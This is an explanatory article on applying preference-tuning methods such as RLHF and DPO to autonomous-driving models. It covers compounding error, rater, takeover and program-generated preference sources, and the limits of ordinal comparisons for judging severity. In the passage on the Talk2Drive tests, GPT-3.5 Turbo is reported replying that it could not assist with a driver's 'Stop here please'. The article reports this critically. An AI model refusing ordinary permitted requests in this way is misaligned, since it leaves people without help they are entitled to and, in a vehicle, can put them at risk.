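# Preference tuning in safety-critical control: whether methods built for chat suit driving

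## What preference tuning is and how it reached driving

Preference tuning is a stage of AI training that follows imitation. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce a large record of behaviour, such as human writing or driving. It gains most of its competence this way, but the record includes bad behaviour as well as good, and imitation alone gives the model no way to tell them apart. In preference tuning, people, or programs standing in for them, compare two behaviours for the same situation and mark one as better. Training then makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

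Preference tuning became famous through chat assistants, and researchers now apply it to models that drive cars. Mistakes are more dangerous in driving, where a bad plan can kill someone, than in chat, where a bad answer usually wastes some of the reader's time. The method's success in chat therefore does not settle whether it is adequate for driving.

The best-known form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was used on simulated robots and Atari games before it was used on chat. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each choice took three to five seconds, and the model learned most of the tasks from a few hours of these comparisons or less. About an hour was enough for some behaviours that nobody knew how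 to score by formula, including a backflip and "driving with the flow of traffic" in an Atari game, where mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

### RLHF step by step

The version of preference tuning adopted for chat models comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it in three steps to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that did what its user asked.

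1. Contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings: a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The language model produced fresh answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher.

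The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues stated that the model was tuned mostly to the preferences of their 40 contractors and of the researchers themselves.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two behaviours in the same situation, the chance that a person prefers A is

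$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, stress that only the difference counts. Add a hundred to both scores and every prediction stays where it was, so no point on the scale marks a behaviour as acceptable. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, because people slip now and then however obvious the choice.

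RLHF then needs a brake. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they think of it as a rule that turns observations into actions, and RLHF keeps two policies in play. The reference policy is the model as it stood after imitation, and it stays frozen. The other starts as a copy and changes. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

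which is the average score of the behaviour $y$ in the situation $x$, less a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL term measures how far the two sets of probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because the reward model has only seen behaviour like that of the reference policy, and its scores grow unreliable elsewhere. Without it, the policy would also tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

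### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Running reinforcement learning against a separate reward model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses algebra to eliminate both the reinforcement learning and the reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

The penalised objective above has a known best solution: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the score, this gives

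$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the situation alone. Both behaviours in a preference pair share the situation, so $c(x)$ drops out as soon as one score is subtracted from the other, and subtraction is all that Bradley-Terry requires. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training drives down, in which no reward model appears. Write $g(y)$ for $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of a behaviour $y$. The loss for one preference pair is then

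$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred behaviour and $y_l$ the rejected one. At the start the trained policy and the reference policy are identical, so the expression in brackets is zero. Training increases it by making the preferred behaviour more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference policy. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly and hardly any to pairs that it already orders correctly with confidence. The formula does not include the harm that the rejected behaviour would have done.

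The reference policy constrains the model less in DPO than in RLHF, which penalizes drift from that policy throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO's limit on drift holds only at the ideal solution, which makes DPO more likely to overfit, or learn the quirks of its examples.

### What a driving model puts out

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that maps camera images, a route instruction and the car's own motion directly to a plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how these models are trained. Training follows the same order as for chat models. The network first learns to imitate expert drives and is then refined, usually with the imitation-trained model as the reference policy.

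The plan is normally a trajectory, a path with timing. In *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo benchmark (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the trajectory is twenty points covering the next five seconds. A conventional controller turns the points into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some models also output these commands themselves. The model in *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has one branch for the trajectory and another for direct control. It averages the steering and throttle from the two branches but uses the stronger of their two braking values.

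A vision-language-action model controls a car or robot and is built on a language model. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use one that takes in a front camera image and the current speed as text. It produces a short sentence on what to do and why, then a path and a speed profile that follow from that sentence. To train it on emergencies, they replaced mild labels such as "Decelerate to stay behind" with "Stop now to avoid a collision", and relied on the link between words and actions to make the car brake sooner.

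Language-model methods carry over to many driving models with little change because these models now build a trajectory the way a language model builds a sentence. They choose one token after another from a fixed list, where each token stands for a small movement. The probability of a whole trajectory is then as easy to compute as the probability of a sentence, and the DPO loss can be computed from these probabilities alone.

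The goals of preference tuning have changed more than its mathematics, and they are more demanding in driving than in language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), preference tuning in language models is now largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while a separate round of reinforcement learning handles tasks whose answers a program can check. In driving, *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) lists yielding to pedestrians and keeping safe gaps among the behaviors that imitation neglects and preference tuning should supply.

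### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, the model proposes a plan for a recorded scene, and the tester scores it against the recording. The plan has no effect on what the model sees next. In closed-loop testing, the model steers in a simulator or on a road, so its actions affect the situations it meets. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that sits slightly off the centre of its lane. In an open-loop test, the error is a few centimetres in every frame and looks negligible. In a closed-loop test, the small errors build on one another until the car leaves the road. They conclude that open-loop scores are auxiliary indicators, not final evidence of driving quality.

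Some benchmarks, such as the original version of NAVSIM, fall in between. In NAVSIM, the model plans once and the benchmark rolls the plan forward for a few seconds, but the other road users do not react. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator and traffic that responds.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues report that DPO raised their model's score by almost 12% on a measure of agreement with human raters. Both this measure and their second one, distance from a recorded path, are open-loop. The gain therefore shows that the plans look better to raters, but not whether a car following them would recover from its own mistakes.

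### Three sources of preference

Papers on driving use phrases like "human preference" and "expert feedback" for signals that come from quite different places.

Human raters are the obvious source of preference data. For *WOD-E2E*, expert labellers scored three possible five-second trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10. These scores are cardinal feedback because they show how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas a simple choice is ordinal and shows only which is better. Human ratings can also be used without DPO. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the scores from 479 scenes directly as the reward for reinforcement learning, and its model's test score rose from 7.91 to 7.99. The scale it used has a minimum of 4 for trajectories unlike any the labellers rated, so one that ends in a crash can get the same score as one that is merely clumsy.

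Some methods replace the rater with automatic scores from rules or another model. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues drew twelve candidate trajectories from the reference policy, had a vision-language model pick the best, and paired it with each of the other eleven. This method cannot select a manoeuvre that the reference policy never produces. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead uses rule-based scores, multiplying their components rather than adding them so that a high mark for one cannot simply make up for a failure in another. It then trains on single trajectories marked as desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. DriveDPO, another tuned driving policy, also uses rule-based safety scores.

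Preference pairs can also come from takeovers, when a human driver judges that the system is about to do something wrong and grabs the wheel. The driver's action becomes the preferred behaviour and the model's becomes the rejected one. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, collected such pairs from people wearing virtual-reality headsets. The drivers supervised replays of cases in which the model had got stuck or crashed, and took over when they saw danger.

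Some "expert takeovers" involve no person. In *TakeAD* the expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the true position of every object from the simulator. It takes control for two seconds when it foresees a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a set threshold. Liu and colleagues say that it simulates the human because no public takeover data existed. Gao and colleagues use the same program, yet Yang and colleagues describe their material as human takeover data. The term RLHF is also now used more loosely. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) reward their model for staying close to recorded human trajectories of a chosen style, such as aggressive driving. They compute the reward from the distance to those trajectories, not with a model fitted to human comparisons.

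The training method and the source of the signal are therefore separate choices. Fang and colleagues ran DPO on takeovers by human drivers, and Xu, Jerfel and colleagues ran it on the picks of a vision-language model. Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used takeovers by PDM-Lite, but the first group trained with a variant of DPO and the second with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A finding about one choice need not apply to the other. If raters misjudge speed from video, rater data would be less reliable under any training method, but takeover data would not be affected. A flaw in the DPO loss would remain even if every preference label were correct.

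### The doubt, as four premises

The case against relying on preference tuning in a car rests on four premises.

1. Errors differ greatly in severity. An untidy lane change and a collision with a pedestrian are both errors, and only if they cost about the same would it be enough to count them.
2. Comparisons record little of that difference. The same mark separates a smooth stop from a slightly rough one and a safe pass from a fatal one. Part of this is a matter of proof, and it applies to ordinal feedback with much more force than to ratings.
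3. The worst errors are too rare to appear in the data. When Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult situations, about 0.03% remained after human review, and a difficult situation is still a long way from an accident. Takeovers on real roads make the gap wider, because the driver steps in precisely so that the accident does not happen. Simulators can produce crashes on demand, so there the premise is weaker.
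4. In physical control nobody can undo them. A chat user who gets a bad answer can ask again. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on robots, names irreversible interactions as one of the difficulties in moving preference learning from language models to vision-language-action models. The ordinary remedy in software is to release a model, collect its failures and train on them, and on a public road that means waiting for the crashes.

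## Why driving asks more of alignment than chat does

A collision can't be undone, but few driving errors end in one. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) describes a study that used cameras and sensors in cars to record 241 drivers over about two million miles. Researchers counted 82 crashes, including struck kerbs, and only 15 of these appeared in police reports. They also counted 761 near-crashes, in which a driver had to brake or swerve hard, and 8,295 milder incidents that still called for evasive action. Crashes made up less than 1% of all these events.

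People can correct most driving errors, but they have to do it immediately. A sceptical reader can check a chat answer before acting on it, whereas a planned trajectory goes straight to the controller. When a car drives itself, the model has to correct the errors. Skilled drivers rarely get into trouble, and Yang and colleagues note that recovery behaviour is scarce in training data.

### How small errors grow

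The car that drifts a few centimetres per frame until it leaves its lane is an instance of compounding error. Suppose a model imitates an expert and picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. Over $T$ steps one would expect about $\epsilon T$ mistakes. But a mistake can put the model in a situation that no expert ever entered, where its error rate may be far higher. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of the worst case. The chance that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the model is lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

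$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000 and a thousand steps, $\epsilon T$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon T^2$ is 100.

How close driving comes to this worst case depends on how easily the car can recover from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small on a wide, empty road, where the expert is back on course within a few steps, but beside a drop one wrong action can add cost for the whole rest of the journey.

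"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested imitation learning on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were too similar to show the model how to recover from mistakes. The researchers then let the model drive, had the expert supply the correct steering for the situations it got into, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, the kart never fell off.

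This matters for the choice of preference data. Takeovers begin in situations that the model's own driving caused, much like the data that corrected the kart's driving. Pairs that rank alternative trajectories for a recorded frame don't start from such situations, so tuning on them could improve every plan the raters see without making the model any better at recovering once it has drifted.

Some theory suggests that compounding error is worse in physical control than in text. When a model picks from a fixed list, as it does with words, the error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and a suitable loss can remove the growth in some cases. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions it can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In their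 construction, the error after $T$ steps grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$ until it reaches a ceiling. At that rate, it would grow about 130-fold in 100 steps. The learner faces one of two systems and has too little data to tell which. The expert corrections that stabilise each system would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies them faithfully destabilises one of the two.

The proof covers smooth, simple policies that react only to the current state and are trained on demonstrations alone, without knowledge of the system's dynamics. Engineers know a car's dynamics quite well, but not the behavior of other people on the road. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the error shrinks if the policy commits to several actions at a time or the expert data are sufficiently varied, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)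 develops both remedies. Turning movements into tokens, as many driving models do, does not by itself solve the problem, because rounding each movement to the nearest token introduces a small error that can also compound exponentially.

Errors also compound in language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which models received the plan and all the knowledge they needed, and only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier ones. Larger models showed the same effect, while models that reasoned before answering showed less of it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, adds that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It concludes that success increasingly depends on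 the software around the model, which catches failures before they build up. An agent's software can often run a test and try again, whereas a car has to correct its drift while moving.

### An error rate worked through

A simple calculation shows how much depends on recovery. Let a car make $n$ safety-relevant decisions per mile, let each go wrong with probability $p$, and let a share $q$ of those errors end in a serious crash. Then

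$$\text{serious crashes per million miles} = 10^6 \times n \times p \times q$$

If a car made one decision per mile and got one in 10,000 wrong, its error rate would be superb for a chat model. But if every error caused a serious crash, the car would have 100 serious crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.21 in the human benchmark that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates.

| Share of errors that end in a serious crash | Serious crashes per million miles | Compared with the human benchmark |
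|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 476 times as many |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 48 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 5 times as many |
| 1 in 476 | 0.21 | equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | about half as many |

The top row is an upper limit that no real car would reach. The number of decisions is a guess, and probably too low. At 30 miles an hour a mile takes two minutes, so a model that makes one safety-relevant decision every second would make 120 per mile, which would multiply every figure in the middle column by 120. The formula does not require errors to be independent, but they must be counted consistently. A three-second drift could count as one error or, if checked every tenth of a second, as thirty.

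Records of human driving suggest that the share of errors ending in a serious crash can be very small. The 100-car drivers had roughly 4,600 crashes, near-crashes and incidents per million miles. Against a benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, that is about one serious crash for every 22,000 events. The comparison is crude, since the two figures come from different roads and are two decades apart. But if the imaginary car recovered as often, its 100 errors per million miles would lead to about 0.005 serious crashes. A car with that error rate could therefore be hundreds of times worse than a human driver or dozens of times better, depending on how often it recovers.

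However, we can't assume that a model recovers from errors at the human rate, which is hard to estimate even for humans. *Overview: The SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* describes a larger American project with 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in about 35 million miles. Crashes make up 36% of these events, compared with 10% in the 100-car study. The two studies found almost the same number of crashes per million miles, 44 and 41, so nearly all of the gap comes from the near-crashes. Differences in what the analysts counted as a near-crash may explain much of it. A model's errors may also differ in kind from a human's. A human who drifts while glancing at a phone looks up and sees the problem, but a model that has failed to detect a cyclist may never detect them.

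### Too little time, and no safe way to refuse

Chat models are safer because they can reason at length before they answer and can decline to answer. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined what happens to both abilities when a general-purpose language model sits between the driver and the controls.

One study tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's speech and passes the text to a language model, which chooses a script to operate the vehicle. The test used 30 commands spoken into a laptop microphone, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park, and repeated the set with four models, all since replaced by newer ones. The study compared the models' choices with a list of keyword rules, but the rules were sometimes questionable, so a choice that disagreed with them was not necessarily a mistake.

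| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 63% |

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 105 seconds. Gemini was slow because it reasoned before answering, and Feakins and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unsuitable for cars. Reasoning reduces compounding errors in long text tasks, but it is hard to fit into the time available in traffic. These delays are for large models interpreting speech. A smaller model built for driving can be much faster, but it still has to act by a deadline that it cannot postpone.

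Some of the actions were worse than the delays. All four models and the keyword rules responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane. Three of the models moved to the right lane in response to a remark that the vehicle in front was "weird". In Claude's run, the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, and the system moved left. When the driver said "Stop here please" at a junction, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist.

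Developers tune chat models to refuse requests that look risky because an unhelpful answer usually does less harm than a dangerous one. A driving model has no equivalent of refusing. If it withholds an action, the car continues at its present speed, and if it stops in a live lane, someone may drive into it. Pulling over safely requires choosing a place to stop and judging a gap in traffic, and the model can get either wrong.

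Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen, but 30 commands are too few to show how often they would. They also identify a design problem that testing more commands would not solve. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model controls neither its data nor its training, yet must show that the model is safe in a particular vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, suggests reward modelling as one way to align a system with human values. In practice, the laboratory that made the model does most RLHF of this kind, using feedback from people who have chat in mind.

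### Who gives the feedback and who gets hurt

The person who rates a chat answer is often in much the same position as the person who will use it. On the road, many of the people at risk have no contact with the system until it drives past them. Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. Waymo's benchmarks imply that average human drivers would have had about a thousand crashes with injuries over that distance, including 93 involving pedestrians and 65 involving cyclists.

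Tuning a car to its occupant's taste can leave out the preferences of other people on the road. *Drive My Way* (2026) fits a vision-language-action model to the habits of individual drivers and scores it partly on how well its driving matches their preferences. A driver who likes small gaps and quick overtaking can teach the model both. The score doesn't include the preferences of the cyclist being overtaken, though the evaluation does end a route at the first collision.

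The method allows developers to ask other people. Expert labellers can mark a trajectory down for frightening a pedestrian, and Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*, proposed putting human-controlled pedestrians into the simulation. They considered it impractical to ask people for a preference on every frame, so participants would wear sensors, and a language model would interpret a sudden rise in heart rate as a preference against the manoeuvre. They had built only the first parts of this system. Heart rate is also an uncertain measure of danger, since the pedestrian most at risk may not have seen the car.

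Chat can also harm people outside the conversation, such as a person an answer defames or a customer who receives an agent's mistaken email, but such people are a less regular part of chat than pedestrians are of driving.

### Chat errors also vary in severity

The case against preference tuning in cars assumes that driving errors differ greatly in how bad they are, but chat errors do too. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a substantial invention stated with confidence, such as a non-existent statute), and a third settled large disagreements. Three human experts also scored 519 of the answers.

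Wang then compared models that made about equally many errors. Of the 210 pairs, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different severity profiles when scored to match human judgement. The language models' scores alone gave 31 such pairs. The pair Wang presents as the clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, is a poor one here because the two differ in overall profile but make almost exactly the same number of errors at severity 3.0 or above, about 4,260 per million questions.

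Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick are a more telling pair. On a subset of 4,000 questions, Gemma made fewer errors than Maverick (39% against 55%) but about 21 times as many with a severity of 3.0 or above. On the full set, both erred about 55% of the time, but Gemma still made 371 errors at 3.0 or above, while Maverick made only 107 at 2.5 or above. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because one of the two judges often failed on answers from small models like Gemma. The gap is narrower among larger models. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both erred on 59% of the subset, but Mistral made 2.3 times as many severe errors.

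The absolute numbers deserve little trust, because the judges agreed only moderately with each other and, in a small check against a human rater, flagged about five times too many answers as severe. The finding that error counts can hide severity is more reliable. Another of Wang's results is relevant to predicting crashes from minor faults. Wang tried to forecast each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The forecast came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for most of the rest. Severe errors were also often of a different type. Most mild errors were facts recalled wrongly, while the largest group of severe errors were things the model had made up.

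The scale measures how misleading an answer is, not its consequences for the reader. An invented court case scores 4 whether a lawyer cites it in a filing or a student dismisses it. In driving, harm follows directly from the system's action rather than from what a reader does with an answer.

That gap narrows when chat models become agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents took through its models, such as running code or sending messages. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic had its own model classify each action without the rest of the session as context, and some actions may have been simulated. By these figures, most agents are still much better protected than a driverless car.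 But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and users supervise agents less closely as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

### Where driving is easier

Driving has an advantage over chat in that sensors can record a collision. Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report even minor collisions to the road-safety regulator, and engineers can use the car's sensor data to estimate how violent an impact was. Wang's judges, by contrast, often could not agree on how bad a wrong answer was, and many chat answers have no agreed fact to check against.

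A simulator can detect a crash and penalise it directly, so developers do not need preference data to teach a model that crashes are bad. Yang and colleagues see preference tuning as naturally suited to choosing the more appropriate of several feasible trajectories. If developers used it only for that, and relied on other methods to prevent collisions, much of the worry about comparisons would no longer apply. The remaining worry is dangerous driving that does not end in a collision. A collision count does not distinguish a car that misses a child by twenty centimetres from one that slowed down in good time.

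### Differences of kind and of degree

The clearest difference in kind between driving and chat is that a moving car has no neutral action. A chat model can stop, and so can most agents. Anthropic found that its coding agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but a car at speed cannot wait for an answer. This is also why driving has a fixed deadline, which rules out some of the best remedies for chat errors. The exponential growth of errors under continuous actions would be another difference in kind, but only if the conditions of the proof hold, and it is unclear whether they do for a modern driving model.

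The other differences are of degree. Chat errors also compound, vary in severity and hurt people who gave no feedback, and an agent's mistakes can be irreversible. In driving, all of this is part of the ordinary task, and usually nobody can step in. These differences can still determine whether a car is safe. Of two cars with the same error rate, one can be much safer than a human driver and the other unfit for the road, because a larger share of the second car's errors end in a serious crash. To make a car safe, preference tuning would have to lower that share or make all errors extremely rare. Lowering the share requires training data that mark some errors as far worse than others.

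## What comparisons can and cannot say about severity

A preference pair records which of two behaviours is better but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no algorithm that learns only from such ordinal comparisons can always pick the model its developer would most want.

In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous error in medical advice on one of three prompts, and a second model gives slightly better-written answers to the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. If the correction is worth 100 points and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model leads by 100 to 0.4, but the win count doesn't show the size of these differences.

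### Why more comparisons do not help

The proof needs only two models and two situations. In driving terms, suppose policy A stops sooner for a child in the road, policy B pulls up more smoothly at the kerb, and they otherwise drive identically. Two developers compare the policies in each situation and agree that A is better with the child and B is better at the kerb. But the first developer gives more weight to the child and prefers A overall, while the second gives more weight to the kerb and prefers B. Their comparisons are identical, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons returns the same policy to both, and one developer gets the policy they didn't want. More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

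No reasonable developer would hold the second view, but the comparisons don't rule it out. The knowledge that the child matters more therefore has to enter training some other way.

The theorem shows that every such algorithm fails for some developer and some set of available models, but not that failure is common. It also requires a trade-off, because if a third policy handled both the child and the kerb well, both developers would choose it. Finally, it assumes that a given comparison always gets the same label, whereas real raters sometimes disagree, and their disagreements may carry information about the strength of their preferences.

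Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by following 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Every pair starts with a loss of $\ln 2$, so a higher loss means that tuning moved the model towards the rejected answer, relative to the preferred one. The loss measures training rather than quality, and some of the rises may be ordinary failures to generalise. The experiment also doesn't show that the worsened pairs were the important ones.

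### Labels with a price

To measure the size of each preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one. Their CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 of these judgements on chat conversations, made by five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The labellers reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. The price was high (6.34) for a pair made up of a full explanation of data structures and a spreadsheet error message, and low (0.13) for a pair of accurate accounts of the nuclear family.

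The researchers then replaced the DPO loss with one that has a target. If $w$ is the stated price, the loss for a pair is

$$\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] - w\big)^2$$

so training widens the gap between the two answers until it matches the price, and a cheap improvement stops pulling early.

In the most direct test, labellers compared two whole models that differed on only three prompts. The cardinal method matched their choice in 90% of 401 trials, and DPO matched it in 83%. In a simulation where a reward model supplied the "true" scores, the cardinal method had a 50% higher average score, and its lead was largest on the pairs with the widest gaps. The results with real labels were more modest, and the table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each tuned model favoured the preferred answer.

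| Pairs counted | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |

As the theory predicts, the cardinal version gives up some style and gains some substance. But most of these figures are close to chance, and they depend heavily on $\beta$. On the price-weighted measure, with $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO scored 47% and the cardinal version 76%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, they scored 23% and 28%. The cardinal version led both times, but changing $\beta$ moved its score more than changing the method did. The experiments support the claim that cardinal labels help a chat model set priorities, but they involve no physical harm and no outcome that is a thousand times worse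 than another.

### Severity inferred from agreement

The Bradley-Terry model offers a way around the theorem by assuming that raters make more mistakes when two behaviours are close in value. If they do, how often they disagree measures the gap. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that, with unlimited data, noise of this form reveals the size of the differences as well as their order. Raters who never made a mistake would reveal less. The result depends on the precise form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal magnitudes.

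A driving example shows what this method makes of severity. Suppose raters prefer a drive without a collision to one with a collision 99% of the time, and a smooth ride to a jerky one 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 = 4.60 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 = 2.94$$

The collision counts 1.6 times as much as the jerky ride, whether it dents a bumper or kills a pedestrian. For it to count even ten times as much, the gap would have to be 29.4. Raters would then choose the collision about once in six trillion comparisons, which is far less often than people press the wrong button.

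Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This correction is sensible, but it makes the inferred severity depend on a guess. If a share $s$ of answers is random, agreement cannot exceed $1 - s/2$, and a pair at that ceiling has an infinite inferred gap.

| Assumed share of random answers | Collision gap (99% agreement) | Jerky-ride gap (95% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.60 | 2.94 |
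| 1% | 5.28 | 3.04 |
| 2% | infinite | 3.16 |
| 10% | impossible | infinite |

Changing the assumed slip rate by one percentage point can change the estimated severity of a collision from less than twice as bad as a jerky ride to infinitely worse. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they chose a rate of 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead. This is an improvement, but when raters agree almost as often as the slip rate allows, a few accidental clicks still determine the result.

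Agreement of 99% may be optimistic. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites an earlier study of preference learning in which people made errors in 12% to 37% of comparisons. At a 12% error rate the gap is 1.99, so if raters mislabelled a collision that often, it would count for less than the jerky ride in the example.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. Raters may split evenly because two trajectories are nearly the same, or because one is much smoother and the other leaves a cyclist much more room. Bradley-Terry gives both pairs a score gap near zero. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forcing an undecided person to choose hides whether they are indifferent or conflicted, and can distort the priorities a learner infers.

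Most datasets don't contain agreement rates, because each pair gets a single label. One label doesn't limit how large the fitted gap can grow, and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that with near-unanimous labels the gap implied by DPO tends to infinity for any value of $\beta$. The figures 4.60 and 2.94 therefore describe an ideal case. In a real run, the gap also depends on when training stops and how the network generalises from similar pairs.

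The best defence of Bradley-Terry is that neural networks generalise. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues explain in *ResponseRank* (2025), a network gives similar behaviours similar scores, so labels on many similar pairs can stand in for repeated labels on one pair. They tested this on simulated choices with known values and found that the gaps between an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated with the true gaps in value. Their own method also uses signals of preference strength, such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. This method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data.

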